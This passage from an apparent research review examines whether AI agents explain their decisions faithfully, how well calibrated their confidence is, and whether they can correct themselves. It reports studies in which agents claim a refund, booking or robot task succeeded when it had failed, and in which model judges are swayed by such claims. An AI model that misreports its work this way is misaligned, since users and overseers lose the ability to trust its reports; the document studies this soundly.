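It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, which start at 0.6 billion parameters, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Together with the weak effect of size in the sufficiency test, this suggests that increasing size helps very small models but matters much less for larger ones.

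In all of these cases, the models gave a yes-or-no answer about a short description, so the gains may not carry over to an agent that has spent an hour negotiating or editing files. The models also explained their answers beforehand in some cases and afterwards in others, whereas an agent questioned after a dialogue always explains afterwards.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

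An explanation could help predict a model's decisions without drawing on any self-knowledge. If most models treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease, any competent model could write an explanation that helps predict what another will do. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own behavior often resembled those of outside observers.

To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain with each kind of explanation for the top three models in each family.

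| Model family | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models explained themselves slightly but consistently better than outsiders did. The researchers attribute this to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. However, an outsider's explanation produced about nine tenths of the gain that a model's own explanation did. The difference might also come from self-simulation, since a model that works through the case again will tend to weigh the evidence in its usual way.

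Researchers disagree about how much access a model needs before its reports count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only an accurate report of an internal state and a causal connection between that state and the report. Even this standard rules out many self-explanations. When they asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the rhythm. Gemini could not read anything aloud, and they concluded that it was imitating the way human writers describe their work. They did accept a model's correct report of its own temperature setting as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting had shaped the text from which the model inferred it.

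Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that someone could meet this low bar for introspection by looking at a thermometer reading taken while they slept and correctly saying whether they have a fever, even though anyone else could read the thermometer too. They propose that introspection should be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

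The models in the temperature experiments described earlier failed this stricter test. They had no advantage in judging their own temperature setting, and their judgments were no better than chance. However, it is odd to expect a model to know its temperature, because the setting affects how the software picks words from the model's predictions and is not part of the model's own computation.

Two training experiments give more favourable results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same information. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts this as evidence of privileged access, but points out that the model may succeed by simulating its own response. The model also needed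 special training, and it may know what it would do without knowing why.

The other experiment, by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), is closer to the question of reasons. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights, so that a model might, for example, give much more weight to natural light than to quiet when choosing a flat. The models could then report which features they had learned to weigh heavily, and they could not have guessed this from common sense because the weights were random. But the researchers acknowledge that training may have given the models stored knowledge about their own preferences, which they could report without monitoring any particular decision. Such an agent could describe its general policy accurately and still be wrong about an occasion when something else drove its choice.

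Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts test whether a model can notice something in its current processing. Researchers alter the model's activations by adding a pattern that represents a concept, tell the model that this may have happened, and ask whether it detects anything. Some models report a planted concept in some of the trials where one was added, and rarely when none was. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel suspected that the models might only be detecting that something was unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a particular concept.

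Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also frequently reported prompts that manipulated them through text as interventions on their activations. When given a separate option for text manipulation, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The Claude model Lindsey used might do better, but the researchers couldn't test it. Their results still show that success in the original design doesn't prove a model can tell where a disturbance came from.

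The same paper criticises experiments in which models learn from examples in the prompt to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' activations. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted these labels about as well as the model did. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

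There is reasonable evidence that models have some privileged access, particularly after training, but little evidence that their ordinary self-explanations depend on it much. If a user asks an agent for its reasons, the answer will probably be only slightly better informed than one from another good model with the same transcript.

### What a transcript cannot show

Reordering the slots could show whether position drove the laboratory agent's choice. It is much harder to tell whether the agent drew on the original cause of that choice when it wrote its explanation.

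Eftekharizadeh explains that reading more transcripts won't help because different processes can produce the same text. When a model follows the expert's advice without mentioning it, the advice may have played no part in producing the explanation, or it may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it, for instance by influencing which arguments the model chose. Nor would a mention of the expert prove that the model had consulted its earlier decision, since the model could read the expert's opinion in the transcript and infer that the opinion probably mattered.

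Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make the related objection that tests comparing a model's outputs measure whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether an explanation reflects its inner workings. Their alternative, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. The score would be low if slot order mattered most to the booking but the thawing time mattered most to the explanation. This is closer to the model's internal process, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a comparison doesn't directly assess what the explanation says. A model could rely on the two-hour limit for both the booking and the explanation and still misstate it.

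Researchers with access to a model's internals can look directly for what caused its decision, but the results are easy to misread. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which a model answered a question into the run in which it explained the answer. This shifted the model's predictions about how the explanation would begin, as expected if the explanation reused the earlier decision. But activations from a run in which an expert had recommended a different option shifted them by almost the same amount (0.189 compared with 0.194), so most of the effect came from inserting activations at all rather than from their content.

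In another test, Eftekharizadeh used the model's activations to predict, with high accuracy, which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh then changed the activations along the direction that carried this information. In the strongest case, this had a clear effect on the explanation run, larger than the effect of a random direction with similar geometry. A stricter control used the same fitting procedure with scrambled labels. The resulting direction contained no real information about the expert's choice, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

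Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes subtracting the effect of a matched control, which resembles the real intervention but lacks the information in question, and counting only what remains. The proposal also calls for checking that both interventions changed the activations by similar amounts. One model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the main criterion on one measure, but the two interventions differed in size, so something else could explain the result. These findings don't prove that explanations ignore the original cause, because a failed test covers only the pathway that the researchers examined, and the model may use another. The experiments also used small models, so they are weak evidence about whether the largest ones reuse their earlier decisions.

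### Explanations as justifications

Some philosophers and researchers would say these tests measure the wrong thing. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants a justification, meaning reasons that would, if true, make sense of the answer. Choi sees no reason to demand more of a language model than of a person. On this view, a model's justification can be correct even though the model has no access to the computation behind its answer, just as a textbook author can correctly explain an event they never witnessed.

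Sarkar, who objects to the word "explanation", calls the same texts "simulacra of justification". Choi's reply is persuasive when the user only needs to judge the answer. A doctor can assess the medical argument for a diagnosis regardless of what led the model to it. Likewise, whether or not the laboratory agent's explanation is faithful, a member of the research group can see that it fails as a justification because it ignores the two-hour limit.

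But Choi's contrast between a justification and a trace of the model's activations leaves out the question of which considerations made a difference to the decision. Suppose an agent rejects a job applicant and cites a lack of experience. The applicant may have too little experience, which would justify the rejection. If the agent would have accepted a younger applicant with the same experience, however, the employer needs to know that age decided the matter, and can find this out without inspecting activations. The dilemma with the swerving car has the same structure. Many people would accept refusing to take active measures as a justification, but GPT-5.2 abandoned that principle when the men and women changed places.

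How much this matters depends on what the user has to decide. A user deciding whether to keep a single booking can check the justification against the thawing time and the two-hour limit. Before letting the agent make the next hundred bookings, the user also needs to know whether it tends to pick the last slot in the list, because that habit will sometimes ruin a sample, even though it also produces some bookings that are easy to justify.

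## How confident do agents remain when their conclusion is wrong?

The laboratory agent said it was 95% sure of a booking that would have ruined the sample. Researchers judge such a number by comparing stated confidence with results over many tasks.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask for one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes showing a model its earlier answer and asking it to pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can instead use the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Many agents give no number, so users have to judge their confidence from a sentence such as "Your refund has been processed."

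### How to score confidence

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The simplest measure is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If an agent says it is 95% sure on each of ten tasks and gets six right, the gap is 95 − 60 = 35 percentage points.

A small gap between average confidence and accuracy can hide large errors that cancel out. An agent might claim 90% confidence on tasks where it is right half the time, and 50% on an equal number of tasks where it is right 90% of the time. Its overall gap is zero, even though its confidence is off by 40 percentage points on both sets of tasks. The expected calibration error avoids this problem by grouping answers with similar confidence, measuring the size of the gap in each group, and averaging the results, weighted by the number of answers in each group. This agent's expected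 calibration error is 0.40.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the ten tasks at 95% confidence:

(6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.3625

If the agent had said 60% each time, it would have scored (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. When confidence is constant, the Brier score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) plus the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The first score is therefore 0.24 + 0.35² = 0.3625, of which 0.1225 is due to overconfidence. An agent that gives the same confidence for every task gets its best score by giving its true success rate.

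But a constant 60% doesn't help a user find the four wrong answers. The agent also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means the agent tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

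| Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 85% | 31 | 0.2905 | 1 |

The agent in the last row is badly overconfident, and a user who trusted its 85% confidence would probably accept its four mistakes. Someone familiar with its usual confidence levels could still find all four by checking every answer below 90%.

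### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, it saw the task and could explore the code. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code changes and could read files but not run tests.

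The table compares the actual success rates with the average predictions. The "before" and "looking for bugs" figures come from adding the reported overconfidence to the actual rate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted at 75% of the steps | Predicted after | Predicted after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
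| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

After finishing its work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success, but its actual success rate was 22%. Its Brier score was 0.65, and it would have done better, scoring about 0.17, by ignoring the patches and always predicting 22%. The other two models would also have done better by always predicting their actual success rates.

Seeing the finished patches did little to help the models distinguish success from failure. AUROC after the work was between 0.51 and 0.58, so a higher confidence estimate from the reviewer barely indicated a better patch. All three models discriminated slightly better before the work, at 0.53 to 0.64, although they had less information then. With only 100 tasks, these differences are not statistically significant.

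Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that it might not know the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

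Confidence fell during the work about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, which was below its success rate. When it reviewed the finished patches, its average was 61%. A reviewer who sees only the patch doesn't see the false starts behind it, which may explain some of the increase. The prompt used during the work also told the agent to look for signs of confusion, which could have encouraged doubt.

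Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite pattern in several leading models, whose overconfidence worsened as they progressed through multi-step tasks. We therefore can't assume that an agent's confidence rises or falls steadily as it works. They also found that the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success. Because those estimates were too high, the models took on costly tasks that they were likely to fail.

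### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also instructed the reviewer to search for bugs and edge cases before giving a probability, instead of judging whether the patch was correct. This produced the best calibration of the methods they compared for all three models. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Reviewers gave 45% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, down from 72%.

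In one case, an incomplete patch added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched the surrounding code and was 85% confident in the patch. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the output, and was 25% confident.

The average improvement could come from finding real bugs or from lowering confidence in all patches, good or bad. GPT only became less confident overall. Its confidence fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, and its AUROC did not improve. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, so these two models seem to have found some real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant.

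For GPT, statistically correcting the confidence stated in the ordinary reviews worked much better than the new instructions, reducing calibration error to 0.01. This kind of correction uses past results to convert stated confidence into a realistic probability. Because GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, the corrected probabilities would mostly sit near its 35% success rate. A user would know roughly how often GPT succeeds but have little idea which patches to reject.

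Bug-finding reviews also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23. All three models remained at least 20 points overconfident.

### What the coding results can tell us about other agents

The size of these gaps depends partly on how hard the tasks are. SWE-bench Pro is hard, but a model that always reports 77% confidence would be underconfident on tasks where it succeeds 90% of the time. AUROC better measures whether a model reports lower confidence when it fails, so the low AUROC values are more worrying than the large gaps.

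The reviewer was also a fresh agent with no record of the conversation that produced the patch. An agent explaining itself after a dialogue has that record, including any error messages and its own earlier doubts, so it might do better. But it has also defended its choices during the dialogue, which could make it do worse. Agents' preference for their own work doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, and every combination of reviewer and patch writer was overconfident.

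Long tasks can also make an agent overconfident. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the agent claimed to be 95% sure of the whole task, it would be 35 points overconfident, even though it was justifiably 95% sure of every step. In practice, an early mistake can make later ones more likely, so multiplying the steps' probabilities doesn't give the right answer either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a counterexample that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task.

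Lin and colleagues also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only how far the run had progressed. Averaging over all stages hid overconfidence late in the runs, when a user is most likely to ask for an explanation.

### Success claimed after a failed task

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies how often agents' runs end in "false success", where the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't.

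The main data came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight models, of which 1,730 failed. Advani used word patterns in the closing message to separate false success, such as "has been refunded", from honest failure, such as "I'm unable to process this". Human checkers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they reviewed.

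False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, according to the study's table, although its introduction gives a range of 44% to 52%. Only the agent could change the system in these tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also verify the system's state, and false successes made up only 3% of failures. This might mean agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result. But the 3% is based on 15 cases from a single domain that differs from the others in many ways, and Advani does not claim that checking caused the difference.

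These percentages are shares of failures, so a customer can't use them to judge how much to trust a claim of success. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and falsely claimed success in 616. If they also claimed success whenever they succeeded, about 7% of their claims were false. This figure is rough because the word patterns could not classify a fifth of the failures.

The claims were much less reliable on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps for tasks such as payments and shopping. When they finish, the agents record either success or failure in a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. They recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status (1,425 of 1,879). The published counts include 2,014 recorded successes in total, so about 71% of the agents' claims of success were false.

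That result covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two recorded success whenever they finished. It also excludes runs that stopped without recording a status. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. For these agents, false success made up 88% of failures on easy tasks and 70% on the hardest ones. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made fewer calls to the apps than those that admitted failure, so they may have stopped too early.

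Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, found a similar problem when language models controlled a simulated household robot. The robot had to put three objects on a shelf and then swap a mug and a cube. It could carry only one object at a time, so it had to find a temporary place for the mug or the cube. The model then reported whether it thought it had succeeded, and the researchers checked this against the objects' positions in the simulation.

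GPT-4.1 completed the swap in 44.4% of runs, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2%, DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 100%, though Claude had only 16 runs. DeepSeek reported success every time, so it was wrong in about 75 of its 306 runs. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also claimed success in some of their failed runs. Sometimes a model refused to start on the grounds that it had already finished, and the researchers counted ten refusals in a row as a failure.

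The robot's system saved each report in memory, labelled with the model's own verdict, for the model to consult before later tasks. If the model wrongly judged that a plan had succeeded, it could later use that failed plan as an example of success. Shaji and colleagues think this may explain why Qwen3 Coder succeeded slightly less often at swapping when it had more memories, though the overall effect of memory was inconclusive.

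### Why model judges miss false success

Companies often use another language model to judge whether an agent has completed its task. Advani tested five such judges on 295 customer-service runs, with five sets of instructions. The best AUROC for telling false success from real success was 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not raise the best score.

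The judges seem to have relied heavily on the wording of the agents' messages. Three of the judges scored messages that claimed completion more favourably than messages that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task had succeeded. An agent that wrote "your reservation has been updated" could therefore score better than one that said it couldn't make the change, even though neither had changed the reservation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its best score when Advani removed the closing message.

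The text contained some of the information that judges needed. Advani trained a simple classifier to recognise false success from words and pairs of words. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

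Advani's AppWorld result doesn't show that judges mistake failures for successes. Advani gave the judges lists of app calls and asked whether each agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false success from honest failure. The best AUROC was 0.54, but every run in this comparison had failed, so a perfect judge would always say "not completed" and score 0.5.

### How reasoning can raise confidence in a wrong answer

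Reasoning for longer does not always lead a model to notice its mistakes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate of false success on tau2-bench, at 79% of its failures. Advani reports that the model often reasoned that an action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured the effect of reasoning on confidence more directly. Seven models answered questions on 57 subjects, once immediately and once after reasoning through at least three steps. The researchers measured confidence by the probability each model gave to the letter of its chosen answer, rather than by asking the model how confident it was.

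Reasoning improved accuracy, but it also raised confidence, more for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration error increased for five of the seven models and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions where a model chose the same option both times, so that changes in accuracy could not affect the comparison. On these questions, calibration error rose for all seven models, for example from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

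Writing out its reasoning probably makes a model more confident because the reasoning becomes part of its input. When the model answers immediately, the probability of option C depends on the question alone. If it first writes three sentences in favour of C, those sentences make C the obvious way to finish the text and raise its probability, even if they contain a mistake. Fu and colleagues compare this to findings that people become more confident in an answer after explaining it.

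Even flawed reasoning can raise a model's confidence. One model was asked which of four conditions is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrongly described all four as symptoms, then chose the correct answer anyway, with confidence about ten points higher than when it had answered immediately. The final probability can still be somewhat informative. In another example, coherent but mistaken reasoning led a model to a wrong answer with 94% confidence, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning.

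An agent that explains itself after a dialogue has already decided, so its explanation can't improve the original choice as reasoning beforehand can. But if it states its confidence after the explanation, the same mechanism could operate, because the number would follow several sentences that support the choice. The laboratory agent, for example, wrote that the sample would be fully thawed by 16:00 before it stated 95% confidence. Fu and colleagues did not test this situation, so the parallel is plausible but unproven. Their models are also old, and a probability computed from tokens may not match the confidence a model states in words.

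Some evidence on confidence after an answer is more encouraging. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated their confidence before and after answering questions. The later estimates were usually better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although most of the improvements were modest. The improvements were largest in mathematics, perhaps because working through a problem reveals how hard it is. In the coding study, by contrast, the reviewer saw the finished work without having to do it.

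A model's confidence after answering may also reflect how committed it is to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions and later chose whether to keep their answers or abstain. Using only a model's internal activations from just after it answered, researchers could predict this choice much better than whether the answer was right. For Gemma 4, the AUROC was 0.94 for the choice and 0.66 for correctness. So when an agent says it is 95% sure, that figure may be a better guide to whether it will keep its answer than to whether the answer is right.

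### What models can tell about their own errors

Models have some information about whether they are right. The best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models answer open questions and then give the probability that each answer was true, a measure they called P(True). The results were encouraging across a range of tasks, and they improved when a model could look at several of its own attempts before judging one.

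Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, applied P(True) to agents. Each of five models read the transcript of its own finished run and judged whether it had succeeded, which is closer to a self-explanation than the coding study's set-up. The models handled simulated customers in the three tau2-bench domains and completed BFCL, a set of multi-turn tasks with tools.

On BFCL, the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, which is good enough to help a user decide which runs to check first. On the airline tasks, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, and three of the five models tended to be more confident about their failures than their successes. These values are imprecise because there were only 50 airline tasks, but they don't suggest that a user could rely on the models' judgments there. Across the customer-service tasks, the calibration error of the models' self-assessments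 ranged from 0.05 to 0.56.

A model's general ability didn't predict how well it could judge itself. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66. Comparing the confidence of different models can also be misleading. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the authorship study described earlier, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six models and the highest stated confidence in one set of sessions.

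Models may also have useful information that they don't put into words. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a coding agent had succeeded. They tested three small models on three kinds of task. The better of their two methods reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 for every pairing of model and task, while a method based on token probabilities was often close to chance. But they trained the classifiers on runs with known results, and the classifiers' success doesn't show that an agent could report the same information if a user asked. They also did not compare the classifiers with the agents' stated confidence.

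Training can bring an agent's stated confidence closer to its results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers had an agent state its confidence at each step of simulated household tasks and rewarded it for how closely this matched the final outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. Most of the improvement came from the agent recognising which tasks it was likely to fail. It had more difficulty telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. A laboratory agent trained this way might learn that it often fails at bookings with two time limits and lower its confidence for all of them, but still be unable to tell whether 16:00 was one of its mistakes.

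## Can an agent check its own conclusion when asked about it?

An agent with poorly calibrated confidence might still catch a mistake by checking its work. Users often hope for this when they ask "Are you sure?" or "Why 16:00?" The more likely the agent would be to give the same reply after a wrong answer, the less users learn from that reply.

### What makes a check a validation

Passing a check supports a conclusion only if right conclusions are more likely to pass than wrong ones. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 bookings are right, and a check passes 95% of the right bookings and 20% of the wrong ones. It passes 57 right bookings and 8 wrong ones, so a booking that passes has about an 88% chance of being right (57 of 65). Only 3 of the 35 bookings that fail are right, so failing lowers the chance to about 9%.

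The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if right / pass rate if wrong)

Here that gives odds of (0.60/0.40) × (0.95/0.20) = 1.5 × 4.75 = 7.125, which is again a probability of 88%. The second fraction, 0.95/0.20, is the likelihood ratio. If an agent would defend its booking equally well whether or not it was right, the ratio is 1, and someone who was 60% confident before reading the explanation should still be 60% confident afterwards. Extra detail or a firmer tone should raise that confidence only if the agent writes that way more often when it is right.

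For the laboratory agent, looking up the reservation has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the lookup would succeed for any slot the agent had booked. Checking whether the sample will have thawed would rule out 11:00 but not 14:00 or 16:00. Only a check that includes the two-hour limit would reject 16:00.

A second check helps only if it could reject a conclusion that the first one accepted. Two independent checks with the rates above would raise the chance from 60% to 97%. But if the agent asks itself twice whether the sample will have thawed, it will get the same answer, and the user will learn nothing from the second check. An agent that forgot the two-hour limit when it chose the slot may well forget it again when it checks the choice, which is the main reason to doubt a model's review of its own work.

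Users rarely know the two pass rates for their agent. Researchers can estimate them by asking models questions with known answers, telling them to check their responses, and counting how many right answers and how many wrong answers the models change.

### Asking a model to look again

Intrinsic self-correction is a model's attempt to correct its answer without outside feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models at the time struggled to do this on reasoning tasks and sometimes did worse after trying. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes a related finding that models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases, which may be a main reason they failed to correct them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*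 cites a 2024 survey of this research by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues to support the claim that self-correction without feedback is generally unreliable.

Asking a model to check its answers can lower its accuracy even if it is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If it then changes 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, it gains 18 correct answers and loses 21, so its score falls to 67.

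In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three models from 2024 about causation, logical fallacies and statistical puzzles, then told them to "think again carefully". GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 changed so many right answers that they did worse the second time, while GPT-4o did not.

The wording of the request also mattered a lot. On the causation questions, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers after the simple request, but 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. The questions were the same, so Mistral probably made most of the changes after the simple request because of the wording, not because it had found errors.

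Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven newer models on questions about subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered the same way four times, and used up to 150 that it got right and 150 that it got wrong. They mainly studied users who argue, but in a control condition the user only said "Please double-check your answer", up to three times.

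The table shows how often six of the models kept their answers. The last column gives the result of the odds formula for a user who starts out 60% confident in the answer, counting a kept answer as a passed check.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Chance that a kept answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 97.2% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 99.3% | 95.2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 87.6% | 63% |
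| Ministral 3 3B | 78.7% | 60.3% | 66% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96.0% | 66.7% | 68% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 88.7% | 61.2% | 68% |

GPT-6 Luna kept nearly all its wrong answers after double-checking them, so the fact that it keeps an answer is almost no evidence that the answer is right. A kept answer is slightly better evidence with the small Ministral models, which changed a third or more of their wrong answers. But the smallest of them also changed about one in five of its right answers.

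These figures probably understate how much a second attempt can help. Basta and colleagues excluded questions that a model answered inconsistently, which are the ones where a second attempt is most likely to help. Their models also had no tools for looking up facts or running calculations. Still, consistent errors are a serious problem for users, who can't discover them by asking again.

### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

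Correcting a mistake can involve up to three tasks. The laboratory agent would have to detect that its booking is wrong, locate the fault in its reasoning (the missing two-hour limit), and correct the booking to 14:00. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured these abilities separately in three models, using 500 math problems per model.

The strongest model, from DeepSeek, made only 30 errors and corrected 17% of them without help. GPT-3.5 made 168 errors and a Claude model made 148, and they corrected them at 1.6 to 1.7 times that rate. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. This is plausible because a strong model has already solved the easy problems. It would also fit the results for the GPT-6 models, which made fewer consistent errors than any other model except DeepSeek-V3.2 and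 almost never corrected them when asked.

But the DeepSeek model's 17% correction rate means it corrected only five of 30 errors. With so few cases, its true rate could easily be anywhere between 7% and 34%, a range that includes the rates of the two weaker models, so the paradox may be due to chance.

The Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected more than a quarter of them, so it must have fixed some without detecting them, presumably by solving the problem again. Repeated rounds of reflection raised its correction rate to 61%. That rate covers only problems the model had got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many right answers the same procedure would change to wrong ones.

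All three models became worse at correcting an error when given hints about where it was. This is surprising, but a model wrote the hints, so some of them may have pointed to the wrong step. Li recommends repeating the test with error locations marked by people.

If models correct errors mainly by solving the problem again, users may do better to ask for a fresh solution than for a review of the old one. Asking an agent for its reasons doesn't encourage it to do either, because it can answer by restating its earlier argument.

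### When the agent learns that it was wrong

Some studies of "self-reflection" report large improvements, but they tell the model which answers to reconsider. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct answer and wrote notes for itself, such as an explanation of its error or a list of instructions. The researchers removed the correct answer from most of these notes, and the model then used the notes to try the question again. Every kind of reflection raised the score of every model.

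The models never reconsidered the questions they had got right, so their scores could not fall. Even a model that was told only that it was wrong, and wrote no notes, did significantly better. A model can improve in this way without finding its mistake. If it rules out its first answer to a four-option question and guesses among the other three, it will be right a third of the time, which would raise a score of 70% to 80%. Renze and Guven suggest that the model may have chosen its second most likely answer.

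The experiment shows that models can use the information that they are wrong. A user who asks the laboratory agent about its booking cannot provide that information, because the user is asking to find out whether the booking is wrong.

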